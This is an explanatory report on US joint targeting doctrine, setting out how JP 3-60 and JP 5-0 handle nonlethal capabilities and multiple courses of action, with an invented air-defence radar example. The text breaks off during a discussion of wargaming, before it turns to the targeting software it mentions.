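# Nonlethal capabilities and multiple courses of action in US joint targeting doctrine, and what targeting software does to them

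## What is joint targeting, and how binding is its doctrine?

Joint targeting is the process by which US commanders and their staffs decide what to act against in a military operation, prioritize those targets and match a means of action to each. "Joint" means that two or more services, such as the Army and the Air Force, take part under a single joint force commander (JFC), who sets the targeting guidance. The central text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (JP 3-60), whose most recent edition with a public text is dated 28 September 2018. It is doctrine, the written guidance from which officers learn how US forces plan and fight.

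### Targets, capabilities and effects

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for "possible engagement or action". It can be a facility, a person, an organization, a piece of equipment or something virtual, such as a website. The definition does not specify the kind of action. A capability is any means of affecting a target, such as a bomb, a radio jammer, a cyber operation or a meeting with a local leader.

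An effect is a change in the physical state or behaviour of a target, or of the larger system to which it belongs. A nonlethal effect is such a change without killing or physical destruction. One effect often produces another. For example, bombing a communications node destroys equipment at once, and over the following days the adversary's headquarters may lose control of units in the field. With nonlethal actions, even the immediate effect can take time to appear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of talks with an armed group's moderate leaders, meant to stop the group's attacks on civilians. The staff may need hours or days to tell whether the talks have had their immediate effect.

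Targets matter only for what they contribute to the joint force commander's objectives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn staffs against "simply servicing a list of targets" and against choosing targets because a particular weapon or aircraft is available.

In deliberate targeting, staffs plan action in advance against targets they already know about. In dynamic targeting, they handle targets that appear, or change in importance, during current operations, which usually means the 24-hour period under way. The difference is in timing rather than the kind of target, so a mobile missile launcher can fall under either heading, depending on when somebody finds it. Planners prepare an action against an "on-call" target ahead of time, and the force carries it out dynamically once it has the target's location. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both cases but accept a less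 complete file on a dynamic target, provided that the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements for action.

### The six phases

The joint targeting cycle runs from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. The components do much of the work. They are the air, land, maritime and special operations forces under the joint force commander (JFC), each with its own commander and staff.

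1. *Commander's objectives, targeting guidance, and intent.* The JFC, working from the guidance of the President and the Secretary of Defense, sets out what the operation is to achieve, which targets have priority and which actions against them are authorized. Staffs carry this guidance into every later phase, together with measures for judging success.
2. *Target development and prioritization.* Intelligence staffs study the adversary's systems, build a file on each candidate target and check it against the JFC's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Components and other organizations then nominate targets for a set period, and the staff merges the nominations into a draft joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL).
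3. *Capabilities analysis.* Component staffs look for each target's vulnerabilities, match capabilities to them and estimate the consequences. They hand on a list of feasible matches, each of which is an asset-target interaction (ATI) in doctrine's vocabulary.
4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* Component planners set the results of the two previous phases beside the forces actually available and draw up a plan. The JFC, or an officer to whom the JFC has delegated the decision, approves, rejects or amends the draft JIPTL, and the components send tasking orders to their units.
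5. *Mission planning and force execution.* Units plan their missions in detail, confirm that the targets are still valid and carry out the orders. Dynamic targeting takes place here, in six quick steps of its own: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Mission reports and fresh intelligence go forward to the assessors.
6. *Combat assessment.* Component and joint staffs compare the results with the intended effects, estimate any unintended damage and recommend whether to act again. Their findings feed the JFC's next round of guidance and the next target list.

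The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe targeting as a cycle whose numbered steps may overlap or run at the same time. A place on the JIPTL does not guarantee action. A draft list may hold more targets than the force can engage in the period, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. Events can still move a target above or below that line.

A joint targeting coordination board normally integrates the components' work. The JFC usually appoints a deputy, the operations director or a component commander to chair it. The board reviews the draft target list and the component plans for the coming days, and leaves the current day's fighting to the operations staff. The JFC normally hears a summary of a plan that a component commander has already approved. By then, staff officers have settled much about which targets and means the JFC will consider.

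The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint a historical case that shows how the parts of joint targeting work together. In September 2003 a US-led task force in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan chose a target for a lethal strike. Its intelligence staff used intercepts, informants and imagery to follow the target until a pattern emerged, while other teams used radio broadcasts and posters to keep civilians away. On the night of 16 September intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. The staff assessed the risk of collateral damage, an AC-130 gunship attacked, and assessors counted eight enemy dead. Aid and medical teams followed. Later intelligence indicated that fighters in the area had orders to split into groups of two to five. Most of the capabilities in this account are nonlethal, and all of them supported a strike that the task force had already chosen.

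### Which text outranks which

Doctrine is one of several kinds of text that targeting officers use, and these texts differ in how binding they are. The law of war and US law rank highest and bind everyone in the process, whatever a manual recommends.

Rules of engagement are directives from higher authority on the use of force, and commanders issue them separately from doctrine. The standing rules for US forces appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), which is marked secret. The Black Vault's *CJCSI 3121.01B*, a page in an online archive of released government records, describes them as rules that dictate how and when US forces can engage in combat or use force. Individual operations add their own rules. Exceptional circumstances can suspend doctrine but not rules of engagement, so a commander who finds the rules too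 restrictive has to ask for a change.

The joint publications and the instructions of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, rank below these. The instructions detail procedures that the publications only outline. One covers estimating collateral damage, another covers referring sensitive targets to the Secretary of Defense or the President, and a third sets the standards for developing a target. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, reported on the May 2016 version of the target development standards, which ran to 230 pages and warned in bold type that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". The publication tends to follow the instruction on points of procedure. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's list of changes for 2018 includes an update of their discussion of target development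 to match the target development instruction.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) ranks joint publications in three tiers. The two volumes of JP 1 are the "capstone", followed by "keystone" publications such as JP 3-0 on operations and JP 5-0 on planning, and then "core" publications on particular subjects, including JP 3-60. If a joint publication conflicts with a manual from a single service, such as the Army, the joint publication prevails unless the Chairman has given more current and specific guidance.

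The drafting rules confirm that doctrine is meant to conform to law and national policy. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff circulate a draft, a participating organization may submit a "critical" comment, the most serious kind, for reasons that include text that might violate US or international law or is inconsistent with national policy.

### How strongly doctrine binds

In the preface to the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the guidance "authoritative" and expect commanders to follow it "except when, in the judgment of the commander, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". They also say they do not intend to restrict the joint force commander's authority to organize the force and carry out the mission as the commander thinks best. Doctrine is thus the default, and a commander who departs from it should have a reason, but the commander decides whether that reason is good enough.

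The wording is softer in the 2025 manual. Its model preface describes doctrine as "official advice", adds that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations", and omits the phrase about exceptional circumstances. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the manual's sample letter from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still uses the phrase "authoritative guidance". Still, the newer preface gives an officer more room to skip a step than the 2018 preface did.

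How binding a sentence in the doctrine is depends on its verb. "Should" marks a recommended practice, which a commander is expected to follow but can depart from with good reason. For example, the commander "should consider" what intelligence a strike would gain or lose. Most of the sentences on alternatives to lethal force use "should". "May" gives permission without creating an expectation. For example, the JFC may set up a joint fires element, a staff cell that coordinates targeting.

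"Must" is harder to interpret. In its strict sense it marks an obligation, often one that comes from outside doctrine. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a fully developed target must comply with the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement before anyone engages it. Elsewhere the word is weaker. The coordination board "must be flexible", and staffs "must use caution" when applying an estimate of a weapon's effectiveness from one situation to another, but nobody could enforce either requirement. A reader of JP 3-60 therefore has to work out what obligation, if any, is behind each "must". The word is also rarer than an outsider might expect, because the 2025 manual includes model instructions for drafting teams to minimize "must, shall, and will".

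Departing from doctrine does not in itself break the law. If a staff considers only one weapon where JP 3-60 recommends looking more widely, the strike may still be lawful. A staff can also complete every phase and still attack something the law protects. Some doctrinal steps do serve a legal duty. The estimate of collateral damage, for example, informs the commander's judgment of proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a staff omits the estimate, whether the attack is unlawful depends on what the commander knew, what harm the commander should have expected, and what precautions were feasible. A commander can also write a doctrinal step into an operation order. Subordinates who then skip it have disobeyed an order, which is more serious than ignoring a recommendation.

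### Which edition the public can read

Access to JP 3-60 has narrowed over the years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) was approved for public release. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), which replaced the 2007 edition, came out through a freedom-of-information request. The Joint Staff provided a complete copy 154 days after the request, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *JP 3-60 Joint Targeting and U.S. Targeted Killings*. The 2018 edition also came out under freedom-of-information law.

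The public record does not make clear whether JP 3-60 has an edition later than 2018. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, lists JP 3-60 among the current publications that only holders of a government access card can open online, but does not date the edition. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) lists JP 3-60 among its references, also without a date. If the Joint Staff has replaced the 2018 edition, the text of the replacement is not public.

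The Joint Targeting School's syllabus is some evidence that the 2018 outline remains in use. The school teaches the same six phases, including "combat assessment", a name introduced in the 2018 revision. Its students still draw up lists of asset-target interactions and rehearse a briefing to the coordination board. But the syllabus shows the doctrine's structure and little of its wording. A "should" in the 2018 edition could since have become a "may" without changing the syllabus, so claims about the strength of particular sentences apply only to that edition.

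### Where software enters

In the 2018 edition, people make nearly all the choices. Analysts propose targets, component staffs match capabilities to them, planners draft plans, and a commander decides on what the staff puts forward. Software now does part of that work. The chief example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), built by Palantir, which US forces use for intelligence and targeting. Alternatives can drop out whenever a staff narrows the options, whether it is choosing a capability for one target or comparing courses of action, which are different ways of accomplishing a whole mission. When software does some of the narrowing, which alternatives still reach the commander?

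## What does doctrine ask staffs to do with nonlethal capabilities?

Staffs compare options such as a bomb, a jammer and a meeting with a local leader mainly in phase 3 of the joint targeting cycle, capabilities analysis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this phase as evaluating "all available capabilities" against the parts of a target that matter most to its function. Component staffs aim to use enough force to create the desired effect, with as little collateral damage and waste as possible.

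### What "nonlethal" covers

In 2013 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote of "nonlethal capabilities", but by 2018 they had largely changed this to capabilities that create nonlethal effects. The newer phrase is more accurate, because one capability can produce both lethal and nonlethal effects. Joint Staff J7's *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018), a best-practice paper by trainers who observe US joint headquarters, describes a strike meant to bring about a surrender. During the US invasion of Panama in 1989, the task force aimed the strike 500 metres away from a Panamanian base and used leaflets and loudspeakers to urge the garrison to surrender. Conversely, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) notes that a psychological operation can lead to riots in which people die.

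For this reason, many headquarters call actions "kinetic" or "non-kinetic" and keep "lethal" and "nonlethal" for effects, according to Joint Staff J7. A kinetic action, such as bombing, works through moving objects or directed energy.

"Non-lethal weapons" is a narrower term than "nonlethal capabilities." Defense Department policy reserves it for weapons, devices and munitions, such as rubber bullets, that are designed to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimizing deaths, permanent injury and unwanted damage. A unit without these weapons can still create nonlethal effects. In 2013 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave an example for each type of target: clearing a facility of its staff so that it stops working, detaining an individual, acting on a virtual target through cyberspace, seizing equipment, and revoking an organization's licence to trade.

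The doctrinal meaning of "nonlethal" is also loose. In discussing threat networks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cite the demoralization of enemy fighters after a long series of deadly strikes as a nonlethal effect. A staff could therefore report that it had planned for nonlethal effects even if it planned to use only bombs. From here on, a nonlethal option means one that does not rely on killing or physical destruction to produce its effect.

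### The four steps of capabilities analysis

The first step is target vulnerability analysis. Analysts have already identified the target's critical elements, the parts it cannot do without. The component staff then looks for every aspect of the target that the force could act on to reduce the target's usefulness to the adversary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define vulnerability broadly, as susceptibility to "damage, disruption, intrusion, interference, or other desired effect". This covers a thin roof, but also dependence on one radio frequency or a commander's distrust of a deputy. Nonlethal means depend on this step because, if an analyst records only the target's size, shape and hardness, planners will later have no vulnerability that a jammer or a negotiator could act on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that functional and cognitive characteristics are often difficult to identify.

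In the second step, capabilities assignment, the component commander matches capabilities to these vulnerabilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that all types of engagement "should be considered". The staff also works out the type and quantity of lethal or nonlethal means needed for the desired effect, which is called weaponeering. In doing so, it "should not arbitrarily exclude" a capability that could produce that effect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that capabilities from other government agencies can make the result more powerful and longer lasting. The step produces a list of asset-target interactions (ATIs), each pairing one capability with one vulnerability.

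The third step is feasibility assessment, which the staff must carry out for every ATI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a weapon that could neutralize a target in a country where US forces have no authority to use lethal force and would not get it. They call that ATI "unfeasible". Nonlethal options also fail this test when permission is missing. Jamming needs coordination with the joint force commander's (JFC's) electronic warfare staff. A cyber operation needs coordination with the commander of US Cyber Command and a JFC who has the authority to act in cyberspace.

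The last step is the effects estimate. For each feasible ATI, the staff should identify the immediate effect and the further effects that follow, such as collateral damage, diplomatic trouble and the later cost of rebuilding. The estimate should also allow for the enemy's repair time and the joint force's own future needs. For example, a JFC may want to stop enemy flights from an airfield that friendly forces intend to capture and use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest talks with local leaders, civil-military work and information operations to deal with such concerns.

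### A radar near homes

In an invented example, an air-defence radar stands at the edge of a town, 150 metres from the nearest houses, and passes aircraft tracks to missile batteries. The JFC wants transport aircraft to cross the area during a two-hour window one night. The desired effect is that the batteries receive no usable tracks in that time. The component staff draws up four ATIs.

| ATI | Vulnerability | Capability assigned | Feasibility | Effects estimate |
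|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Blast can wreck the exposed antenna | Two guided bombs from one aircraft | Feasible: the rules of engagement allow a strike | Radar out of action for months; likely deaths among its crew; possible damage to houses and anger in the town |
| Jamming | Strong noise can hide the echoes the receiver needs | One jamming aircraft on station for two hours | Feasible: an aircraft is free and the electronic warfare staff agrees | Radar blind for two hours, then working again; possible interference with civilian signals |
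| Cyber operation | Tracks travel to the batteries over a network | One intrusion by a supporting cyber unit | Unfeasible in this period: the unit has neither access nor approval | None, because the staff estimates effects only for feasible ATIs |
| Raid | The site has few guards at night | One special operations team with helicopters | Feasible, with high risk to the team | Radar disabled and parts seized; a firefight could kill crew, soldiers or residents |

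All four ATIs look plausible after the second step. The cyber operation is ruled out at the third, before anyone has estimated its effects. It might have remained an option if the staff had asked for access and approval a month earlier. The raid shows why "lethal" or "nonlethal" should describe the effect, since the same raid kills nobody if the guards surrender but is as lethal as the bomb if they fight.

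The result also depends on how the desired effect is worded. The JFC can ask for a range of effects in the concept of operations, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff list "deny", "disrupt", "delay", "suppress", "neutralize", "destroy", "corrupt", "usurp" and "influence" as examples. Jamming fits the radar well if the desired effect is "suppress", but it cannot produce the effect "destroy". In that case the staff may leave jamming out, because doctrine protects capabilities from arbitrary exclusion only if they can create the desired effect. An officer who writes "destroy" out of habit can therefore rule out most nonlethal options before phase 3 begins.

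None of the four rows stands for leaving the radar alone, because an ATI needs an asset. Doctrine does consider inaction elsewhere. In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff included the impact of "not conducting operations against the target" among the questions for validating a target. In 2018 they asked the director of an operations centre to weigh the consequences of taking no action against the effect on other operations when a new target appears. In the radar case, a planner might route the aircraft around the town, but that choice belongs to the wider plan and would not appear in a list of ATIs.

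### Does the wording amount to a requirement?

Doctrine recommends that staffs consider nonlethal means but does not require them to produce a nonlethal option, record one or show one to the commander.

The two operative phrases in phase 3 both use "should", the verb for a recommended practice. A planner can meet the standard of "considered" by thinking about jamming and dismissing it within a minute. The word "arbitrarily" leaves staffs free to exclude a capability for any genuine reason, such as a lack of aircraft. A staff still departs from recommended practice if it never asks whether anything but a bomb would work, or if it rules out jamming merely because nobody in the room knows much about it.

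A third passage concerns restricted targets, which the force may engage only within stated limits. When those limits rule out lethal attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write, commanders "may consider" nonlethal capabilities, but the use of such capabilities "should not be limited to the case where lethal capability use is restricted". They also say staffs should integrate nonlethal considerations throughout an operation, not only in particular phases or missions. They expect nonlethal means to dominate in some settings, such as disaster recovery and deterrence, where lethal action is normally tightly restricted.

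The limits of the recommendation are clearest in phase 4, when component staffs condense their analysis into target files for the planners. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that every target with a weaponeering solution "must" have a collateral damage estimate for each anticipated type of weapon, but in the same list they write that targeting personnel "may also provide" the projected effects of nonlethal means. They also write that the targeting team will normally want several weaponeering solutions for each target, in order of effectiveness, but three sizes of bomb would meet that requirement. A component staff could therefore analyse jamming properly in phase 3, then dismiss it or leave it out of the file in phase 4, without breaking a rule.

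A JFC can close this gap by ordering staffs to include a nonlethal option in each file, or to record why they rejected one.

### How the wording changed

The guidance changed across the public editions of JP 3-60 from 2007, 2013 and 2018. The 2007 edition does not list the four steps. It tells staffs to weigh available capabilities against desired effects, with nonlethal capabilities "as part of this analysis", and a passage on planning says planners should address all lethal and nonlethal options, including those of other agencies and allies. The four steps appear in the 2013 edition, which has the strongest wording of the three, that all engagement types "must be accounted for". The 2018 edition changed this to "should be considered".

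| Subject | 2007 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of means in phase 3 | "should be considered" | "must be accounted for" | "should be considered" |
| Leaving a capability out | "should not arbitrarily exclude" | "should not arbitrarily exclude" | "should not arbitrarily exclude" |
| Nonlethal means where lethal attack is barred | "should consider" | "should consider" | "may consider" |
| Nonlethal means against other targets | Absent from the passage on restricted targets | Use "should not be limited" to restricted targets | Use "should not be limited" to restricted targets |
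| Weaponeering for nonlethal means | Part of the general definition | Some nonlethal capabilities | All capabilities |
| Collateral damage estimate in the target file | "should" | "should" | "must" |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 revision uses weaker verbs in two instructions on nonlethal means and a stronger one for collateral damage estimates. In 2013, staffs were to carry out weaponeering for all lethal capabilities and some nonlethal ones, such as electronic warfare and cyberspace capabilities. The 2018 revision extended this to every capability and asked staffs to consider nonlethal effects during target development as well. Its list of changes mentions a new discussion of nonlethal effects estimates but gives no reason for the weaker verbs.

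The 2018 text gives an officer who wants to insist on a nonlethal option less to quote than the 2013 text did. The new wording isn't evidence of a change in policy, though, because "accounted for" was never precise, and a staff might have met the 2013 wording with a line in a table.

In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that weaponeering was "far more developed" for conventional operations than for "nontraditional methods". In 2013 they still called it "more developed" for munitions than for nonlethal actions. The 2018 discussion of phase 3 also omits this comparison, although the surrounding passage on the data behind munitions estimates is nearly the same. The 2018 text doesn't indicate that nonlethal weaponeering had caught up.

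### Unequal tools

Even a staff that wants to compare a bomb fairly with a nonlethal option has better tools for the bomb, starting with how it records the point of action. The standard aimpoint for a precision weapon is the joint desired point of impact, which has its own code and three-dimensional coordinates that a certified analyst has measured. For a nonlethal action, the staff records a nonlethal reference point. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a link between this point and a target or part of a target, but the point need not correspond to a physical location. A website or a commander's opinion of an ally may have no location to measure.

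Staffs enter nonlethal reference points in the database as aimpoints, which makes nonlethal actions available to any system that reads the database. But "aimpoint" can then mean either a measured position or a general association with a target, and a reader who sees only that word cannot tell which.

The difference in data about effects is larger. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness builds models of what munitions do. Weaponeers enter the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage they want, and delivery details such as altitude and angle of fall. The models return a weapon's predicted effectiveness or the number of weapons needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the output as scientifically valid data that covers most selected targets.

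In the radar example, suppose one bomb has a 0.7 chance of wrecking the antenna. If the two bombs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If the aircraft has a 0.9 chance of arriving and releasing both, the overall chance is 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.82. Specialists can also calculate the effect of jamming if they know the radar's frequencies and power, but the answer depends on the distance and how the crew responds. For talks with a militia leader, a staff has no comparable table and has to rely on the judgment of people who know that leader. Their estimate may be just as good, but it is harder to compare with 0.82 in a briefing.

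Munitions estimates are also limited. They hold only for a particular situation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that they lose accuracy with each step away from the immediate effect. A blast model can predict whether the antenna breaks, but not whether the batteries then stop shooting, because that depends on the whole air-defence system.

Doctrine also gives more detailed guidance on collateral damage for conventional weapons than for nonlethal actions. In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described a five-level method for conventional weapons, built on tables of the distances at which each munition can cause collateral damage. The analyst first confirms the identity and validity of the target and makes a general estimate. At later levels the analyst considers the weapon type, the specific weapon and the construction of nearby buildings, and at the fifth estimates casualties when some harm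 is unavoidable. For nonlethal actions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say only that targeteers should describe the level and extent of the risk, giving diplomatic and public relations consequences as examples. NATO calls collateral damage methods for cyberspace "nascent" and identifies the main danger as an effect spreading from the target to other systems on connected networks.

Assessment is also quicker for bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow one to two hours for an initial report on physical damage, and four to six hours for a fuller report that covers the target's function. Both periods start when the information arrives, so cloud over the target can delay the whole process. A report on the larger system the target belongs to is due daily. For civil affairs, information and cyberspace operations, assessors may need days, weeks or months to tell whether the desired effect has appeared.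 Jamming is not on that list, and a staff may learn within minutes that it has blinded a radar.

These times matter because staffs run several air tasking cycles at once, and the notional cycle begins about 72 hours before a day's missions. A damage report can influence the next round of targets. News that a faction leader has changed sides may arrive many rounds later, when the staff has turned to other work and new officers have replaced some of its members. The Joint Chiefs of Staff anticipate part of this problem, writing that difficulty of assessment "should not be the primary factor" in choosing between direct and indirect effects.

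### NATO's broader definition of a target

A staff's view of what it may target also affects its choice of means. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's definition requires a target to perform a function for the adversary, but does not mention the means used against it. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a lethal or nonlethal capability. It includes psychological as well as physical effects, and mentions mindsets, attitudes and behaviour.

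The United States entered a formal reservation stating that it defines targets less broadly than NATO and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine when it takes part in NATO targeting. For example, a town council might have no tie to the enemy but be able to persuade residents to leave an area before a battle. The council could be a target for persuasion under the NATO definition, but not under the US one, because it does nothing for the adversary. US forces could still talk to the council, but that work would fall to civil affairs or information staffs and need not appear on any target list.

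NATO members disagree on whether only an adversary's entities can be targets. Germany recorded that the 2021 edition imposes this limit, whereas the previous edition drew targets from all the actors in the commander's plan. Germany keeps to the older understanding. The alliance's definition therefore seems to conflict with the body of its doctrine.

A broader definition has not by itself given NATO better tools. The alliance says the integration of cognitive effects (effects on how people think and decide) is "still in its infancy". Member states also control their own cyber capabilities, so a NATO staff may know little about how a national cyber operation would work.

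The narrower US definition has some merit. It keeps neutral civilians off target lists, and the word "target" implies a threat even when the planned action is a conversation. But if that conversation is planned outside the targeting process, which has the analysts and the meetings, staffs may never compare it with a strike.

### What staffs did before current software

In a July 2018 paper, trainers at Joint Staff J7 judged that practice fell short of the doctrine. US staffs were competent at planning kinetic action, they wrote, but "lag[ged] in the ability to integrate and synchronize non-kinetic fires". "Fires" here includes jamming and other actions that create effects on a target. Staffs lagged in combining non-kinetic actions with each other, with strikes and often with troop movements. In the same paper, a senior flag officer recalls that "for the longest time" staffs kept strikes,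 information operations and cyber operations separate and did not fully see how they depended on one another.

The trainers saw several causes. Officers tended to hear the word "target" and think of a physical object to destroy. A headquarters built around one service sometimes kept that service's targeting method instead of the joint cycle, which could introduce a "kinetic bias". Most commonly, one staff section handled joint fires and another handled information operations, so integration depended on how closely the two communicated. Permission to use information-related capabilities was another obstacle, and Joint Staff J7 advised commanders to expect to spend time obtaining it. Commanders also too often used non-kinetic means in reaction to events, when earlier use might have achieved more. The trainers observed that combining kinetic and non-kinetic action "often seems 'unnatural'",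 and leaders had to take control to make it happen.

Joint Staff J7's trainers take their positive examples mostly from the US-led task force that fought the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In 2015 the task force's intelligence staff asked US Central Command and other intelligence organizations to analyse three systems the group depended on. The trainers do not name the three there, but elsewhere they give the group's funding from oil production, transport and sales as an example of such a system. The analysis took many people. The task force then combined ground operations, strikes and non-kinetic action against critical parts of the three systems, and the trainers credit this combination with the group's rapid defeat in key areas.

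The task force also organized work around "named operations" and gave many of them to a subordinate commander with access to outside capabilities such as cyber. Central Command's air operations centre set up a separate cell to analyse non-kinetic capabilities and integrate them in support of the task force. Planners could therefore consult people whose job was to know what a jammer or a cyber unit could do, which made them more likely to consider nonlethal means, as doctrine recommends.

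The vignettes are evidence that such integration was possible, but weaker evidence that it caused the results. Joint Staff J7 chose them to illustrate its advice, and the campaign offers no comparison with what the strikes would have achieved alone. The trainers describe patterns they saw across headquarters but do not count how often staffs proposed, rejected or never discussed a nonlethal option. Their paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not official policy. Still, it comes from inside the Joint Staff, and trainers who help these headquarters have little reason to exaggerate a failing.

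In the Iraq and Syria examples, non-kinetic action accompanied strikes, as it did in the 2003 operation in Afghanistan, where broadcasts and posters supported a gunship attack. Doctrine calls for more than this in phase 3, where jamming is a separate option that could make the bomb unnecessary. A staff can become good at adding leaflets to strike plans without considering whether the strikes are needed.

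### The case for lethal means

An experienced targeting officer might answer that staffs choose bombs because they are often faster and surer, and their results are easier to see. Much of the evidence supports this. Munitions models exist, damage reports arrive within hours, and a destroyed radar stays out of action longer than a jammed one. Joint Staff J7 acknowledges that a non-kinetic action takes time to develop and more time to work. When a mobile missile launcher is about to fire, staffs can't wait a week for permission to enter its network. A failed nonlethal attempt may also lose lives that a strike would have saved, and it can warn the enemy to move.

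The time needed to prepare a cyber operation is a stronger objection in dynamic targeting, where minutes count, than in deliberate targeting, where the staff knows about the target in advance and can start early. In deliberate targeting, preparation time is an obstacle only if no one suggests the operation until the day of the attack. Joint Staff J7 therefore urges commanders to involve the relevant planners from the start and to seek permissions before they need them. It also warns that relying on kinetic action alone can escalate a conflict and use up scarce munitions.

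A bomb is surer than jamming to break the antenna, but the commander in the radar example wants two hours of safe passage. If the enemy has a second radar, destroying the first may achieve little, and the blast will still have broken the houses' windows. Jamming both radars might be more reliable. A staff cannot compare the options by looking only at what each does to the equipment, because the comparison depends on the effect the commander wants.

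Part of the advantage may also be self-reinforcing. Weaponeers trust munitions estimates because they are based on decades of tests and strikes, while a capability that staffs rarely use produces few results for improving its estimates. Staffs can then favour the familiar weapon because it is easier to assess, even where a less familiar one would work. The officer's answer gives good reasons to choose the bomb in many cases, but it does not justify leaving the jammer off the list, because speed and certainty are among the things the staff is supposed to compare.

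## Where does doctrine call for several courses of action?

US staffs develop several courses of action (COAs) when they plan an operation, but nothing in the public doctrine calls for several COAs for each target. The choice between a strike and a quite different way of getting the same result therefore belongs mainly to the joint planning process, which is separate from the joint targeting cycle. The main public text on that process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning* (JP 5-0, 2017).

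### The seven steps of joint planning

1. *Planning initiation.* The President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a commander sees a possible need for military action and starts the planning. The staff works out how much time it has.
2. *Mission analysis.* The staff studies its orders, separates facts from assumptions, and lists the tasks the force has to carry out and the limits on what it may do. The commander approves a mission statement.
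3. *COA development.* Planners draft different ways of accomplishing that mission and test whether each one is valid.
4. *COA analysis and wargaming.* The staff plays each COA through against the enemy's possible responses.
5. *COA comparison.* The staff rates every COA against the same criteria and settles on one to recommend.
6. *COA approval.* The commander chooses a COA, changes it or rejects them all.
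7. *Plan or order development.* The staff expands the chosen COA into a detailed plan or order.

Planning and targeting influence each other. Plans and orders supply the objectives that begin the targeting cycle, and a wargame in step 4 of planning can identify high-value targets. According to JP 3-60, the capabilities analysis in phase 3 of the targeting cycle may also inform the joint force commander's (JFC's) choice of course of action.

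### Drafting the alternatives

A course of action (COA) sets out who will act, what they will do, and when, where, how and why they will do it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest varying COAs by changing how planners use the force's capabilities, including those that work through information, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. A plan built around jamming or persuasion can therefore be a COA in its own right.

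Decisions made in step 2 limit the range of COAs. Every COA must include the same essential tasks, which the force must complete to reach the desired end state. As with the desired effect on a single target, the wording of a task affects which capabilities a COA can use. "Destroy the air defences in the north" commits every COA to destruction, while "keep the northern air corridor open for six days" would let one of them rely on jamming. The commander also describes a general approach before drafting starts, and each COA adds detail to that approach.

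The staff usually develops two or three courses of action (COAs). The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that there should always be more than one way to accomplish a mission, but they also warn that developing several COAs could take more time than the staff has. They give conflicting advice on who should draft the COAs. They suggest separate teams in one passage, to ensure that the COAs are unique, but elsewhere they warn that separate teams working at the same time are more likely to produce similar COAs, and they recommend that one group draft them one at a time.

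Step 3 ends with a briefing at which the commander decides which COAs go forward. The commander can also ask the staff to revise them, combine them or draft more.

### The five tests of a valid COA

A COA must pass five tests before the staff analyses it further:

- *Adequate:* it can accomplish the mission, including every essential task, within the commander's guidance.
- *Feasible:* the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources available.
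- *Acceptable:* the expected gain justifies the cost and risk, and the COA respects limits such as the rules of engagement.
- *Distinguishable:* it differs sufficiently from the other COAs.
- *Complete:* it covers the objectives, the main forces, their deployment and supply, the time needed and the signs of success.

For the "distinguishable" test, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list six ways in which courses of action should differ: the main effort, the scheme of manoeuvre, whether manoeuvres happen in sequence or at the same time, the primary mechanism for accomplishing the mission, the organization of the force, and the use of reserves.

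In the earlier example of an air-defence radar at the edge of a town, suppose the transport aircraft are carrying supplies to a garrison that the enemy has cut off, and the planners offer two COAs. In COA 1, a fighter squadron drops two large bombs on the radar at 01:00 and the transports take the direct route half an hour later. In COA 2, the same squadron drops four smaller bombs, with the same timing and route. The size of the bombs may matter a great deal to people living 150 metres away. But the main effort, route, sequence, mechanism, forces and reserves are all identical, so the two COAs fail the test and are really one COA with two ways of attacking a single target.

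A distinguishable alternative would leave the radar intact and send the transports around the town on a longer route, with an aircraft to jam the radar along the stretch where it could still detect them. Another would also leave the radar intact but send the supplies by road.

A staff can fully follow the rule on several COAs without offering a nonlethal one, because the test does not require COAs to differ in how much they rely on lethal force. Two COAs that both rely on bombing could pass if one enters from the north and the other from the south. Of the six respects, the primary mechanism comes closest to covering reliance on lethal force, but a difference in any of the others may be enough to satisfy a busy commander.

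### Wargaming and comparison

In a wargame, people play out the operation in turns, each with an action, a reaction and a counteraction. Intelligence officers form a "red cell" that plays the enemy and tries to win, while a "blue cell" plays friendly forces. A "green cell" plays neutral populations and aid organizations, so someone has to consider how townspeople would react to a bombing. A "white cell" of senior officers settles disputes.

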